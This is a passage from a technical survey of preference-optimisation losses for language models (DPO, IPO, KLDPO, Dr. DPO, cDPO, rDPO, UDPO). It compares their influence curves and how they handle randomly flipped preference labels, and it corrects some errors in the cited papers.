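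Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give a deeper reason to require a margin. Some model classes can give certain pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms, only slightly different scores. On such a pair, a model that scores both responses equally has almost the lowest achievable loss but may still rank them wrongly, so a low loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. The proof covers any continuous loss that never increases with the margin, including the hinge. Mohri and Zhong recover a guarantee by enforcing a gap between scores, and they present this as a justification for the margins in SLiC and SimPO. They also warn that a uniform gap forces a model to give near-synonyms artificially different scores, so they propose scaling the gap by how much two responses differ in meaning.

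The worst case in Mohri and Zhong's proof is a pair whose ranking hardly matters, so it is a limited argument against the logistic loss. They also find that, for models of limited capacity, squared and cubic versions of the hinge have better guarantees than the logistic loss. With these versions, a comparison's influence has no ceiling and grows with the misfit. Their analysis assumes that there is a ground truth for the labels to reveal, and under that assumption a large misfit is a reason to give a comparison more influence.

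## Squared and exponential losses, and exponential weighting of pairs

Under the logistic loss, a pair at a margin of −6 pulls only 13% harder than a pair at −2, although the model has much further to go to fit it. If the labels are right, this looks wasteful, because the pairs that a model gets most wrong can teach it the most. The squared and exponential losses give these pairs the most influence, with no ceiling:

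$$w_{\text{squared}}(m) = 2(1-m), \qquad w_{\text{exponential}}(m) = e^{-m}.$$

| Margin $m$ | Squared $w$ | Squared $w$ relative to its height at 0 | Exponential $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 14 | 7 | 403 |
| −2 | 6 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.14 |

The squared loss has a negative weight at a margin of 2, so training lowers the margin of a pair that the model already fits well. This was the original reason for using the squared loss on preferences, and its heavy weighting of misfitted pairs is more of a by-product.

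### IPO and the finite target margin

Azar and colleagues proposed the squared loss for preferences, called IPO, in 2023. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they worried that DPO loses a source of regularisation by skipping the reward model, and can give one response all the probability. This can happen because, with Bradley-Terry rewards, a 99.75% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 6, but a unanimous preference corresponds to an infinite difference, which outweighs any drift penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and notes that preference probabilities, unlike DPO's implicit rewards, are bounded.

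IPO therefore uses a probability as the reward. Let $P(y)$ be the chance that $y$ beats a random response from the model that generated the dataset. In the notation used here, IPO solves the RLHF problem with the reward $2P(y)$, so the ideal margin is

$$m = 2\,[P(y_w) - P(y_l)],$$

which always lies between −2 and 2.

Minimizing the squared loss gives this solution without requiring an estimate of $P$. Code each label as $s = 1$ if the first response wins and $s = -1$ if the second does, and write $m_{12}$ for the margin of the first response over the second. The IPO loss is then $(m_{12} - s)^2$, so training fits the margins to the labels by least squares. Least squares fits averages, and the average label of $y$ against random opponents is $P(y) - (1 - P(y)) = 2P(y) - 1$. The −1 is the same for every response and cancels in the margin. The derivation assumes that both responses in a pair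 come independently from the same model.

No step here uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is why *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free". IPO still gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences any better than the logistic loss can. The claim in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that IPO can model non-transitive preferences is therefore true only in a weak sense.

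With 90 votes for A and 10 for B, the squared loss estimates A's lead at 0.8 and the logistic loss estimates it at 2.20. A unanimous vote would raise the squared-loss estimate only to 1, but the logistic estimate would go to infinity. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfits and IPO does not. As with the hinge loss, though, the squared loss limits the lead tightly only if $\beta$ is large enough.

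The finite target also has drawbacks. A correctly ranked pair at a margin of 8 influences the fit as strongly as a misfitted pair at −6, so the squared loss treats very well fitted pairs as outliers. Suppose the reward is $\theta$ times a single feature, and the winner's feature is 1 higher than the loser's in each of 100 pairs. The squared loss gives $\theta = 1$. Adding one correctly labelled pair whose winner's feature is 200 higher lowers the estimate to 0.0075. The truncated quadratic loss, $\max(0, 1-m)^2$, avoids this problem because its weight is zero above the target, and it gives misfitted pairs the same weight as the squared loss does.

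Like the hinge's corner, the target is relative to the reference model, so reaching it does not guarantee a correct ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model with zero IPO loss ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model's log-odds favour the labelled loser by more than $1/\beta$.

### How much harm flips do under the squared loss

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that a flipped pair's influence under IPO goes to infinity as its misfit grows. (Their printed IPO objective has a stray sigmoid, which would bound the influence, but their proof uses the correct gradient.) The result is a fair description of the curve, but it overstates the danger from random flips.

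One reason is that IPO prevents large misfits if the model is flexible enough to reach the ideal solution. In that case no margin falls below −2, so no pair has a weight above 6, three times the weight at zero. A less flexible model can still produce larger misfits.

The other reason is that if the reward is linear in the parameters, the least-squares estimate is linear in the labels. Flipping each label with probability $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies both the average label and the expected estimate by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 20%, every estimated reward difference shrinks to 60% of its clean value, and the ranking stays the same. With the logistic loss, the same flips shrink large differences more than small ones, reducing a difference of 2.20 to 1.05 but a difference of 6 to 1.38. When pairs share parameters, this uneven shrinkage can change the ranking.

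This may help explain why Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, found IPO more accurate than DPO on average when they flipped labels at random. The argument does not apply to flips concentrated on particular kinds of pairs.

### Exponential loss and AdaBoost

In the vote example, the exponential loss estimates A's lead at $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 9 = 1.10$, half of the logistic estimate. Doubling it and applying the logistic function recovers the true probability of 90%. The squared loss estimates the lead at 0.8, which gives the same probability as $(1 + 0.8)/2$. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if the true probability can be recovered from its estimate in this way. The hinge loss is not proper.

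For repeated votes on a single pair, the logistic, squared and exponential losses all give a vote for B nine times the influence of a vote for A, because the pulls must balance at the optimum. The shape of the loss matters only when different pairs share parameters. Suppose again that the reward is $\theta$ times one feature, and that the winner's feature is 1 higher than the loser's in each of 100 correctly labelled pairs. One more pair has its label flipped, and its labelled winner's feature is 10 lower than the loser's.

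| Loss | Estimate of $\theta$ | Fitted probability of each correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 90% |
| Squared | 0.45 | 73% |
| Exponential | 0.21 | 60% |

Under the logistic loss, the size of the flipped pair's gradient can never exceed 10, its leverage. Under the exponential loss, the pair's weight keeps growing with $\theta$ and is ten times that of a correct pair at the optimum, so one wrong label in 101 is enough to bring the model's predictions for the other hundred pairs close to even.

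Tang and colleagues identify the exponential loss as the one behind AdaBoost, a 1995 algorithm that combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Before each round, AdaBoost weights every training example by $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the example's margin under the vote so far, so the examples that the vote gets wrong count most in training the next classifier. The method can work very well on clean data, but it is well known to be sensitive to mislabelled examples. If the vote keeps disagreeing with a wrong label, that example's weight grows each round, and it strongly influences how later classifiers are trained.

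### DiscoPOP's misfitted tail is logistic

A preference loss with an exponential component has done well in experiments, so it might seem to be evidence for exponential influence. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write new loss functions as code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each one, scored it on the dialogue benchmark MT-Bench, and gave GPT-4 the score before asking for the next proposal. After about 100 candidates, they singled out a loss that they named DiscoPOP:

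$$f(m) = \big[1-\sigma(20m)\big]\,\log(1+e^{-m}) + \sigma(20m)\,e^{-m}.$$

The paper prints the formula twice, and the first version has a sign error in the first bracket. The factor $\sigma(20m)$ switches the loss from logistic at clearly negative margins, where the factor is close to 0, to exponential at clearly positive ones, where it is close to 1. At a margin of −2, the exponential term contributes less than $10^{-15}$. DiscoPOP's weights at −6 and −2 are therefore the same as DPO's, 0.998 and 0.88. Only its weight at a margin of 2, which is 0.14, comes from the exponential loss.

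Near zero, the total loss increases with the margin, because the switch moves from the logistic loss, which is 0.69 at zero, to the exponential loss, which is 1. The weight at zero is −0.78. Between margins of about −0.12 and 0.07, training on a pair pushes the model away from that pair's label, which violates the one general requirement that Tang and colleagues impose on a preference loss. Lu and colleagues noticed the reversed gradient and suggest that it might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness. The reversed gradient may also explain a failure that they report. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews with $\beta = 0.01$, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspect a local minimum at negative margins.

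Other losses from the same search provide a better test of how to weight badly misfitted pairs. CELL is an equal blend of the logistic and exponential losses. The exponential part dominates for badly misfitted pairs, so a pair with a margin of −6 gets a weight of 202. PADLL is a logistic loss that counts half as much when the margin is negative. Both beat DPO on MT-Bench, the benchmark that guided the search, scoring 7.93 and 7.94 against DPO's 7.89. On the held-out dialogue and summarisation tasks, CELL scored below DPO on all eight measures, while PADLL scored above it on seven. The largest gap was in win rate against the starting model on dialogue, where CELL reached 72%, DPO 79% and PADLL 81%.

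This is mild evidence against giving misfitted pairs exponential influence. Lu and colleagues tested every loss with DPO's hyperparameters, including a $\beta$ of 0.05 that may not suit the other losses, and did not vary the flip rate.

### KLDPO and the worst-case dataset

An algorithm can also keep the logistic loss for each pair and weight the pairs in a dataset exponentially. The sign of the exponent determines whether this increases or decreases the influence of misfitted pairs.

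*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which gives more weight to pairs with high loss. The method is meant for cases where the eventual users' preferences differ from those in the training data. If most annotators want sympathetic answers and a minority wants practical ones, DPO mostly learns to be sympathetic, and does badly if the eventual users resemble the minority. KLDPO instead minimises the loss on the worst dataset that can be made by reweighting the original one within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence.

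To find the worst dataset, write $\ell_i$ for the DPO loss of pair $i$ and let an adversary choose weights $p_i$ that sum to one. The adversary wants a high average loss but pays a price $\tau$ for moving away from equal weights:

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i - \tau \sum_i p_i \log(n p_i).$$

At the maximum, $\ell_i - \tau \log(n p_i)$ must be the same for every pair, so $p_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. Each training step computes these weights and then lowers the weighted loss. Since $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$, and assuming that the step treats the weights as fixed, a pair's total pull is proportional to

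$$\sigma(m)^{-1/\tau}\,\sigma(-m).$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$ this equals $e^{-m}$, so KLDPO has the same optimum as the exponential loss. Lower temperatures give misfitted pairs even more influence. As $\tau$ goes to infinity, the method becomes DPO.

Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO in three settings. In the first, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mixed fear and anger, mostly favouring fear, and then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training mix but got much worse as the mix changed, while KLDPO stayed stable. In the second, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of quality criteria, such as truthfulness and complexity. KLDPO beat DPO on all five evaluation criteria, including ones not used in training.

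In the third setting, Xu and colleagues scored ten responses per prompt with a reward model, paired the best with the worst, and evaluated the trained models on standard benchmarks. The largest gains were in instruction following and mathematics:

| Model and method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
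| 3B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.005$) | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO did worse at mathematics than the smaller one, so DPO had probably damaged it, and part of KLDPO's advantage may come from avoiding that damage. A temperature of 0.005 is also extreme, because a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times its weight. Each step therefore depends almost entirely on the worst-fitted pair available. Such a method needs very clean labels, which it had here because every label agreed with the reward model's score by construction.

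Guarding against the worst case also weakens the theoretical guarantee. For a model whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters (up to normalisation), Xu and colleagues prove that KLDPO's estimation error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The constant in KLDPO's bound also grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. These are upper bounds, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could improve the rate for robust methods.

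The adversary weights pairs only by their loss, so it cannot distinguish a minority preference from a flipped label. KLDPO protects minority preferences by giving them more weight, but it also gives more weight to flipped labels.

### Dr. DPO and the most favourable dataset

Dr. DPO, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, uses nearly the same formula with the opposite sign. It minimises

$$-\beta' \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(m_i)}{\beta'}\right).$$

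Wu and colleagues derive the Dr. DPO formula by choosing the nearby dataset with the highest log-likelihood, and therefore the lowest loss. This is optimisation for the best case, although they present it as optimisation against a worst case. In their illustration, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, the second because of a flipped label. At $\beta' = 0.1$, Dr. DPO gives them weights of 2.0 and 0.0, whereas a worst-case adversary such as KLDPO's would swap those weights. The proof of their robustness guarantee has the same problem. It bounds the log-likelihood on the ideal data from above, which gives a lower bound on the loss, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Still, choosing the best case is the sensible approach for removing pairs with flipped labels.

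To get the influence of one pair, differentiate the loss over a batch. The exponential simplifies to $\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}$, and the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'}}.$$

As the misfit grows, the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$, which is DPO's usual weight, rises towards 1, while the factor $\omega_i$ falls towards zero. The denominator is the same for every pair in the batch, so the pull of a pair is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\,\sigma(-m)$. This is KLDPO's expression with $-\tau$ replaced by $\beta'$. It peaks at a margin of $-\log\beta'$ and goes to zero on both sides. The table shows each method's weights relative to its weight at a margin of zero.

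| Margin $m$ | KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | DPO | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 403 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 1.76 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues recommend $\beta' = 1$ as the default. At that setting, a pair with a margin of −6 has a hundredth of the influence of a pair with a margin of 0.

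### Why two derivations of Dr. DPO's curve disagree

Fujisawa and colleagues nevertheless list Dr. DPO as bounded but not redescending, and state that its influence approaches the same kind of non-zero limit as DPO's. Their appendix starts from the gradient given above, where the denominator of $\omega$ is an average over all the contaminated data, including both clean and flipped pairs. The influence function describes the limit in which the share of flipped pairs goes to zero, so the denominator should become an average over the clean pairs. In their theorem, however, it is an average over only the flipped pairs, and the proof does not justify the change.

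The result depends on this substitution. With a single flipped pair, the numerator and denominator of $\omega$ are now equal, so $\omega = 1$ at every margin and the curve is the same as DPO's. With several flipped pairs, their weights average to 1 by construction, so their combined influence need not vanish, however badly the model fits them.

Suppose a dataset has 99 clean pairs at a margin of 2 and one flipped pair at −6, with $\beta' = 1$. Averaging over all the data gives a denominator of 0.87 and a weight of 0.003 for the flipped pair. Averaging over the flipped pair alone gives it a weight of 0.998.

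A second derivation avoids the denominator. Because the logarithm is increasing, minimising the Dr. DPO loss over a full dataset is the same as minimising the average of $-\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. That is an ordinary M-estimator with one term per pair, and its influence curve is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\,\sigma(-m)$. Dr. DPO is therefore redescending by Fujisawa and colleagues' own definition. The curve also matches the factor they derive for flipped pairs under their redescending method, Hölder-DPO, with their exponent $\gamma$ equal to $1/\beta'$.

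Their conclusion can still hold in practice when batches are very small, because training computes the denominator over a batch rather than the full dataset. With one pair per batch, $\omega$ is always 1 and Dr. DPO is identical to DPO. The same happens if a developer splits a large batch into single pairs to save memory and computes the loss separately for each. In somewhat larger batches, a flipped pair loses its influence only if the batch also contains pairs that the model fits better.

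## Building a known rate of label flips into the loss

Dr. DPO's curve falls to zero because the method favours pairs that the model already fits. Its derivation does not describe how labels go wrong, but three other methods start from such a description. They assume that annotators' true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a fixed share of the labels is then flipped at random. It seems that a developer who knows or assumes that share should be able to derive the right influence curve.

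In fact the same assumption has led to three different curves. Write $c$ for the assumed flip rate and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for DPO's loss. Eric Mitchell's cDPO (conservative DPO), from a 2023 note, smooths each label, giving the recorded winner a credit of $1-c$ and the recorded loser a credit of $c$. In rDPO (robust DPO), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjust the loss so that the effect of flips cancels on average. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose UDPO (unbiased DPO), which includes the flips in the predicted probability of each label. The losses are

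$$f_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-c)\,\ell(m) + c\,\ell(-m), \qquad f_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-c)\,\ell(m) - c\,\ell(-m)}{1-2c},$$

$$f_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\big[(1-c)\,\sigma(m) + c\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

All three reduce to DPO when $c = 0$. At an assumed flip rate of 20%, their influence curves are very different:

| Margin $m$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 1.331 | 0.007 |
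| −2 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 1.214 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −0.081 | 0.453 | 0.086 |

### cDPO and rDPO shift DPO's curve

Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, cDPO's loss is just $\ell(m) + cm$, and rDPO's is $\ell(m) - cm/(1-2c)$. Each method adds a straight line to the logistic loss, which moves the whole influence curve up or down by a constant:

$$w_{\text{cDPO}} = \sigma(-m) - c, \qquad w_{\text{rDPO}} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{c}{1-2c}.$$

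For badly misfitted pairs, cDPO's weight approaches $1-c$ (0.8 here) and rDPO's approaches $(1-c)/(1-2c)$ (1.33 here). Fujisawa and colleagues therefore classify both methods as bounded but not redescending.

Measured against the weight of an undecided pair, cDPO is less cautious than rDPO, although its raw limit is lower. A pair at a margin of −6 has 2.7 times the weight of a pair at zero under cDPO, 2.0 times under DPO and 1.6 times under rDPO. Neither cDPO nor rDPO makes a label flip less harmful relative to the weight at zero. Flipping a pair with margin $m$ has an effect of $w(m) + w(-m)$ times the leverage. For all three methods, that sum is exactly twice the weight at zero at every margin. Under UDPO, it is also twice the weight at zero for an undecided pair, but it falls to 3% of the weight at zero at a margin of 6.

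### cDPO applies the flips a second time

In the earlier voting example, random flips at a rate of 20% turned a 90–10 split into 74–26 and cut DPO's estimate of A's lead from 2.20 to 1.05. cDPO treats each recorded vote as 80% for the chosen answer and 20% for the other, so A ends up with $0.8 \times 74 + 0.2 \times 26 = 64.4$ votes out of 100. Smoothing at the same rate as the flips therefore pulls the estimate further towards zero, to 0.59.

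Using cDPO to correct for flips therefore makes the bias worse. Chowdhury and colleagues point out more generally that cDPO's expected loss on flipped data differs from DPO's loss on clean data. In their dialogue tests, cDPO did worse than plain DPO.

cDPO has a better defence as a form of regularisation. Unlike DPO's margins, cDPO's stay finite even when the model can fit every label. Each one stops at $\log\frac{1-c}{c}$, which is 1.39 for a flip rate of 20%. This is much like the finite target in IPO, and the title of Mitchell's note refers to the relationship. The flipped pairs still reach the same target in the wrong direction, but the model does not become nearly certain about them.

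### rDPO is right on average

To derive rDPO, look for a loss $\hat f$ whose average over random flips equals the clean loss. The label of a pair with clean margin $m$ survives with probability $1-c$ and otherwise turns the margin into $-m$, so the condition is

$$(1-c)\,\hat f(m) + c\,\hat f(-m) = \ell(m).$$

The same condition must hold with $m$ and $-m$ exchanged, which gives two linear equations in two unknowns. The solution is the rDPO loss. Natarajan had already used this construction for ordinary classifiers in 2013.

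The derivation doesn't depend on the logistic loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it also works for the hinge and squared losses. For the squared loss, the correction moves the target margin from 1 to $1/(1-2c)$. At a flip rate of 20%, the target becomes 1.67, which exactly undoes the shrinkage to 60% that random flips cause under least squares.

The derivation also explains why rDPO gives misfitted pairs more weight than DPO does. rDPO raises the weight of every label by the same amount, without trying to guess which labels are flipped. Since correct labels outnumber flipped ones, the extra weight on balance pushes the margin in the right direction. In the earlier dataset of 60,000 comparisons at a margin of 2, 12,000 are flipped. The clean pairs push the margin up with a total weight of about 21,700, and the flipped pairs push it down with about 14,600. The difference of about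 7,150 is the total weight DPO would give to 60,000 clean pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on any flipped pair, rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO does.

The rDPO loss equals the clean DPO loss when averaged over label flips, but it can be far off on every pair. At a clean margin of 6, the DPO loss is 0.002, while the rDPO loss is −2.00 if the label was not flipped and 8.00 if it was. It takes many pairs for these errors to cancel. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters (up to normalisation), Chowdhury and colleagues bound the estimation error by a quantity proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2c}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of pairs and $c$ is the true flip rate. To reach a given accuracy, rDPO therefore needs about $1/(1-2c)^2$ times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8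 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

This factor is exact only for evenly matched responses. Based on the information in one label, estimating a reward difference of 2 with 20% flips takes about 5 times as many votes as with clean labels, and estimating a difference of 6 takes about 180 times as many. With clean labels, a difference of 6 produces a more lopsided vote than a difference of 4, but after the flips both produce a split of about 80–20. The bound accounts for the extra votes through a constant that grows with the largest margin the model can represent.

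That constant matters in practice because it means rDPO strongly pushes a flexible model toward large margins. As a margin grows, DPO's weight goes to zero, but rDPO's stays above $c/(1-2c)$, or one third in the running example. The loss therefore has no lower limit, and a model that can fit every label keeps raising its margins at a nearly constant rate. Under plain gradient descent with constant leverage, raising a margin from 0 to 12 takes 2.2 times as long as raising it from 0 to 6, compared with about 400 times under DPO. The theory avoids this problem by assuming bounded parameters.

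### UDPO is maximum likelihood with random flips

UDPO follows from writing down the probability of what the annotator's record shows. The recorded label agrees with the model's ranking of the pair either because the annotator reported that preference and nobody flipped it, or because the annotator reported the opposite and somebody did. More generally, the recorded winner wins with probability

$$(1-c)\,\sigma(m) + c\,\sigma(-m) = (1-c)\,\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

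Taking minus the logarithm and dropping the constant gives the loss as Wang and colleagues print it, $-\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}$. Minus its slope is

$$w_{\text{UDPO}}(m) = \frac{e^m}{e^m + a} - \frac{e^m}{e^m + 1}.$$

Both fractions go to zero as the margin falls, so for any $c$ above zero the curve is redescending. It peaks at $m = \tfrac12\log a$, where its height is $(1-\sqrt a)/(1+\sqrt a)$. With a flip rate of 20%, $a$ is 0.25 and the peak height is one third, at a margin of −0.69.

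The likelihood argument for DPO's heavy weighting of surprising labels supports a redescending curve once the likelihood accounts for flips. If no labels are flipped, a label at a margin of −6 has a probability of 0.25%, so it is strong evidence that the model is wrong. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, no label can have a probability below 20%. The loss, before the constant is dropped, therefore cannot exceed $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$, so it levels off and its slope goes to zero.

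The curve can also be written as

$$w_{\text{UDPO}}(m) = \sigma(-m) - \pi(m),$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability, according to the current model, that this particular label was flipped. With $c = 0.2$ that probability is 99% at a margin of −6, 65% at −2, 20% at 0 and 3% at 2. cDPO has the same formula with $\pi(m)$ replaced by a constant 20%. This is the practical content of a relationship that Luo and colleagues note: UDPO's loss is the exact likelihood under a known flip rate, cDPO's is an upper bound on it from Jensen's inequality, and rDPO's is an unbiased correction.

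Wang and colleagues also give the loss a reward-model form, URM (unbiased reward model), in which $m$ is the difference between two rewards. They first show how to correct an ordinary reward model after training on flipped labels. If $m'$ is the fitted margin, the corrected margin is

$$\log \frac{e^{m'} - a}{1 - a\,e^{m'}}.$$

In the voting example, this formula turns 1.05 back into 2.20. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for each new response, and the formula only corrects differences in reward between two responses. The formula is also undefined when $m'$ exceeds $\log(1/a)$, which can easily happen with a flexible reward model. Training with the corrected loss from the start avoids both problems.

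### When the choice between rDPO and UDPO matters

For repeated votes on a single pair, rDPO and UDPO give the same estimate. If a share $q$ of the recorded votes favours A, both set the fitted probability that an annotator prefers A to

$$\hat p = \frac{q - c}{1 - 2c},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. For the 74–26 split it equals $0.54/0.6 = 90\%$, so both recover the original lead of 2.20.

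The difference appears when pairs share parameters. In the earlier one-feature example, 100 pairs are correctly labelled and one flipped pair has a feature difference of 10 instead of 1. With an assumed flip rate of 1%, close to the true rate, the fitted probability of each correct label is 89% under cDPO, 90% under DPO and 91% under rDPO. Under UDPO it approaches 100% as training continues, because the flipped pair loses its influence as $\theta$ grows.

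However, UDPO can discount a flipped label only once the model is reasonable. If the flipped pair's feature difference is 200 instead of 10, it outweighs the other hundred pairs at $\theta = 0$, where the model misfits no pair. Gradient descent starting at 0 settles at about −0.006 and ranks all 100 correctly labeled pairs wrongly, just as it does with the logistic loss. The loss is far lower at large positive values of $\theta$, but training would have to start above about 0.03 to get there.

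Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down this likelihood in 2024 as a step toward rDPO, but rejected it because its expected value differs from the clean DPO loss. Their objection does not affect the estimate, because the loss still has its minimum at the right parameters when the flip rate is correct. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove this in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2026) for FA-DPO, which predates UDPO and uses the same likelihood with a separately estimated flip rate for each pair.

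If the flip model is correct, maximum likelihood is efficient in large samples, which is another reason to prefer UDPO. Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that this likelihood also achieves a nearly optimal rate in finite samples, without debiasing. Earlier work had obtained only a suboptimal rate for it and had concluded that flips called for a specially debiased loss. The error in the new bound is proportional to $1/(1-2c)$, the same factor as in rDPO's bound, so rDPO's unbiasedness does not give it a better rate.

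### Flip rates that are known by design

Statisticians used likelihoods of this kind long before language models. Luo and colleagues cite Copas (1988) and Carroll and Pederson (1993) on logistic regression with misclassified responses, and Crowd-BT (2013), which applies the idea to comparisons and gives each annotator a separate reliability.

Weng and colleagues take the idea from privacy research. Stanley Warner introduced it there in 1965 as randomised response, a way to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. A random device effectively reverses each respondent's answer with a known probability, so no single answer reveals anything for certain, but an analyst can still estimate the population average. A developer can protect annotators' preferences in the same way. The privacy guarantee then sets a minimum for the flip rate $c$. For example, if no recorded label may be more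 than four times as likely under one true preference as under the other, $c$ must be at least 20%.

The three methods' shared assumption is most convincing in this setting, because the developer causes the flips and knows they are random. The labels can also contain ordinary annotation errors. For a squared loss with corrected labels, Weng and colleagues show that arbitrary corruption has a larger effect if it happens after the random flips than before them, by a factor of up to $1/(1-2c)$. The correction magnifies whatever is in the recorded labels, including errors the flip model doesn't cover. Their guarantee for the likelihood covers only the random flips.

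### Overestimating the flip rate

For ordinary annotation errors, nobody knows the flip rate. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are noisy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, suggests assuming 5% to 20% for rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's dialogue data and got the best results with 10%. Wang and colleagues claim that UDPO still finds the right solution whenever the assumed rate is at least as high as the true one, a property they call "parameter downward compatibility." This would be a great practical advantage when the true rate is unknown. They advise setting $a$ high enough to cover the likely noise.

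Their proof shows that if the true flip rate is at most $c$, the expected loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite. This is correct under their assumption that every annotator would prefer the same response if nobody made a mistake. Their demonstration makes the same assumption. They trained a reward model on many labels for one pair, with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. With the ordinary loss, the model's probability for the preferred response converged to 80% or 60%, respectively. With URM set for 40% flips, it stayed close to certainty in both cases.

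Wang and colleagues say that rDPO lacks this tolerance. That is wrong about the optimum, because rDPO's best margin is also infinite under their assumptions, but the two methods approach that optimum differently. If the true rate is 10% and the assumed rate is 20%, rDPO keeps raising the margin with an average weight of at least 0.17 per pair, however large the margin already is, while UDPO's weight shrinks toward zero. That could make UDPO much easier to train with an overestimated rate.

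It is odd to assume that a preference is certain under the Bradley-Terry model, where that requires an infinite reward difference. The formula for $\hat p$ also covers preferences that are not certain. For a true flip rate of 10%, the table gives the preference probability that UDPO and rDPO would both arrive at with unlimited votes on one pair.

| True share of annotators who prefer A | Fitted share, $c = 0.1$ | Fitted share, $c = 0.2$ | Fitted share, $c = 0.3$ |
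|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

With the correct rate, both methods recover the true split. If the assumed rate $c$ is too high, they exaggerate every preference, and once the recorded minority share is no larger than $c$, they treat all of it as error. In the bottom row, flips turn the 90–10 split into 82–18. A developer who assumes 20% flips can attribute the whole 18% to mistakes, so the fitted margin is infinite. With a flexible enough model, one response then takes all the probability, which is the problem IPO was meant to solve.

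The claim of tolerance does hold for rankings. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising UDPO's loss gives the correct ranking for any assumed rate below one half, even when preferences are split. A developer who only needs to know which response most annotators prefer can therefore safely guess high. This may be why a version of UDPO rescaled to a constant peak weight did best at high values of $a$ in their experiments, which measured win rates. Without the rescaling, the peak weight falls from 0.33 at an assumed rate of 20% to 0.10 at 40%, so the same learning rate produces much smaller updates.

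All three methods also assume that flips are equally likely on easy and difficult pairs, which *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) and other papers reject. Even if this assumption holds, we can't infer the flip rate from votes on a single pair. A recorded split of 74–26 fits a true 74–26 split with no flips as well as it fits a true 90–10 split with 20% flips. We can still use repeated labels to check whether an assumed rate is too high, because under random flips no recorded majority can exceed $1-c$ except by chance. If annotators agree 95% of the time on a large set of easy comparisons, the flip rate is at most about 5%.

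## Losses whose influence falls to zero for badly misfitted pairs

UDPO gives little weight to a badly misfitted pair because the developer specifies what share of the labels to distrust. Several other losses have redescending curves without assuming a flip rate. Their rationale is that a label to which the model assigns almost no probability should not change the model at all.

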